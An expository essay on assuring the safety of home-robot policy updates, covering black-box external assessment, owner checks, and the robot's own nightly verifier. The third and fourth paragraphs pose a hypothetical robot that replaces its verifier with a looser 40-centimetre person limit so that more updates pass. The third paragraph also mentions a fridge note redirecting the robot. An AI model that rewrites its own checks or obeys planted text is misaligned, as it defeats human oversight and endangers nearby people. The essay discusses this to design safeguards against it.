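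An outside assessor has less reason to favour release, and EU law may require one for some learned safety functions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assessor could test a policy without seeing its weights, by sending it observations and recording its actions. A run fails if the policy breaks the safety limit or doesn't complete the task, so a robot can't pass by standing still. The assessor also adds errors to the sensor readings and movements to see how much the policy tolerates, which helps set the conditions for release. GS and colleagues demonstrated the method on continuous control tasks, not on home robots.

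An assessor can also keep its test scenes secret, so the maker can't tune the robot to them. But staging 7,100 trials per hazard every month would be expensive. It would be more practical for the assessor to approve the maker's test procedure once and then repeat a sample of the tests.

The owner can't establish that an update is safe, because even a month of 20 tasks a day without a violation shows only that the violation rate is probably below 0.5% per task. But the owner can postpone an update until a visiting grandchild has gone home, and can check local rules that the maker never tested. For example, after an update, a parent could have the robot carry a mug of cold water from the kettle to the sofa and watch whether it goes around the play mat.

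The robot's own verifier, the software that checks its updates, can run every night in the home where the robot works. This makes it useful for rejecting bad updates early. But it shouldn't authorise a release by itself or be able to change its own criteria.

Suppose the verifier rejects any policy that would bring the robot within 50 centimetres of a person. Many updates fail, so the robot replaces the verifier with one that sets the limit at 40 centimetres, and more updates pass. Zhou and colleagues warn that a verifier can drift in this way, approving updates that pass its checks while the physical risk grows. Later versions then build on the updates it approved. A network that both proposes and judges movements may also overlook the same toddler both times. Text that an AI system reads can redirect it, so a note on the fridge must not be able to switch off a safety check.

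The main argument for letting the verifier change is that its criteria may be wrong. If they were written before a grandmother with a walking frame moved in, the verifier may keep approving policies that let the robot pass too close to the frame. But the robot can propose a new criterion without being able to adopt it. Zhou and colleagues would protect the safety requirements while allowing changes to the software that enforces them. For instance, the robot could improve the verifier's person detector, as long as someone else controls the 50-centimetre limit and confirms that the new detector works better.

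To compare an old verifier with a new one, an independent evaluator could start with two identical robots that have the same experience and use each verifier to select updates for one of them. Both robots would then take the same physical tests, which neither verifier could access or change, and the evaluator would set the pass mark beforehand. The number of approved updates would be a poor basis for choosing between the verifiers, because the one with the 40-centimetre limit would probably approve more.
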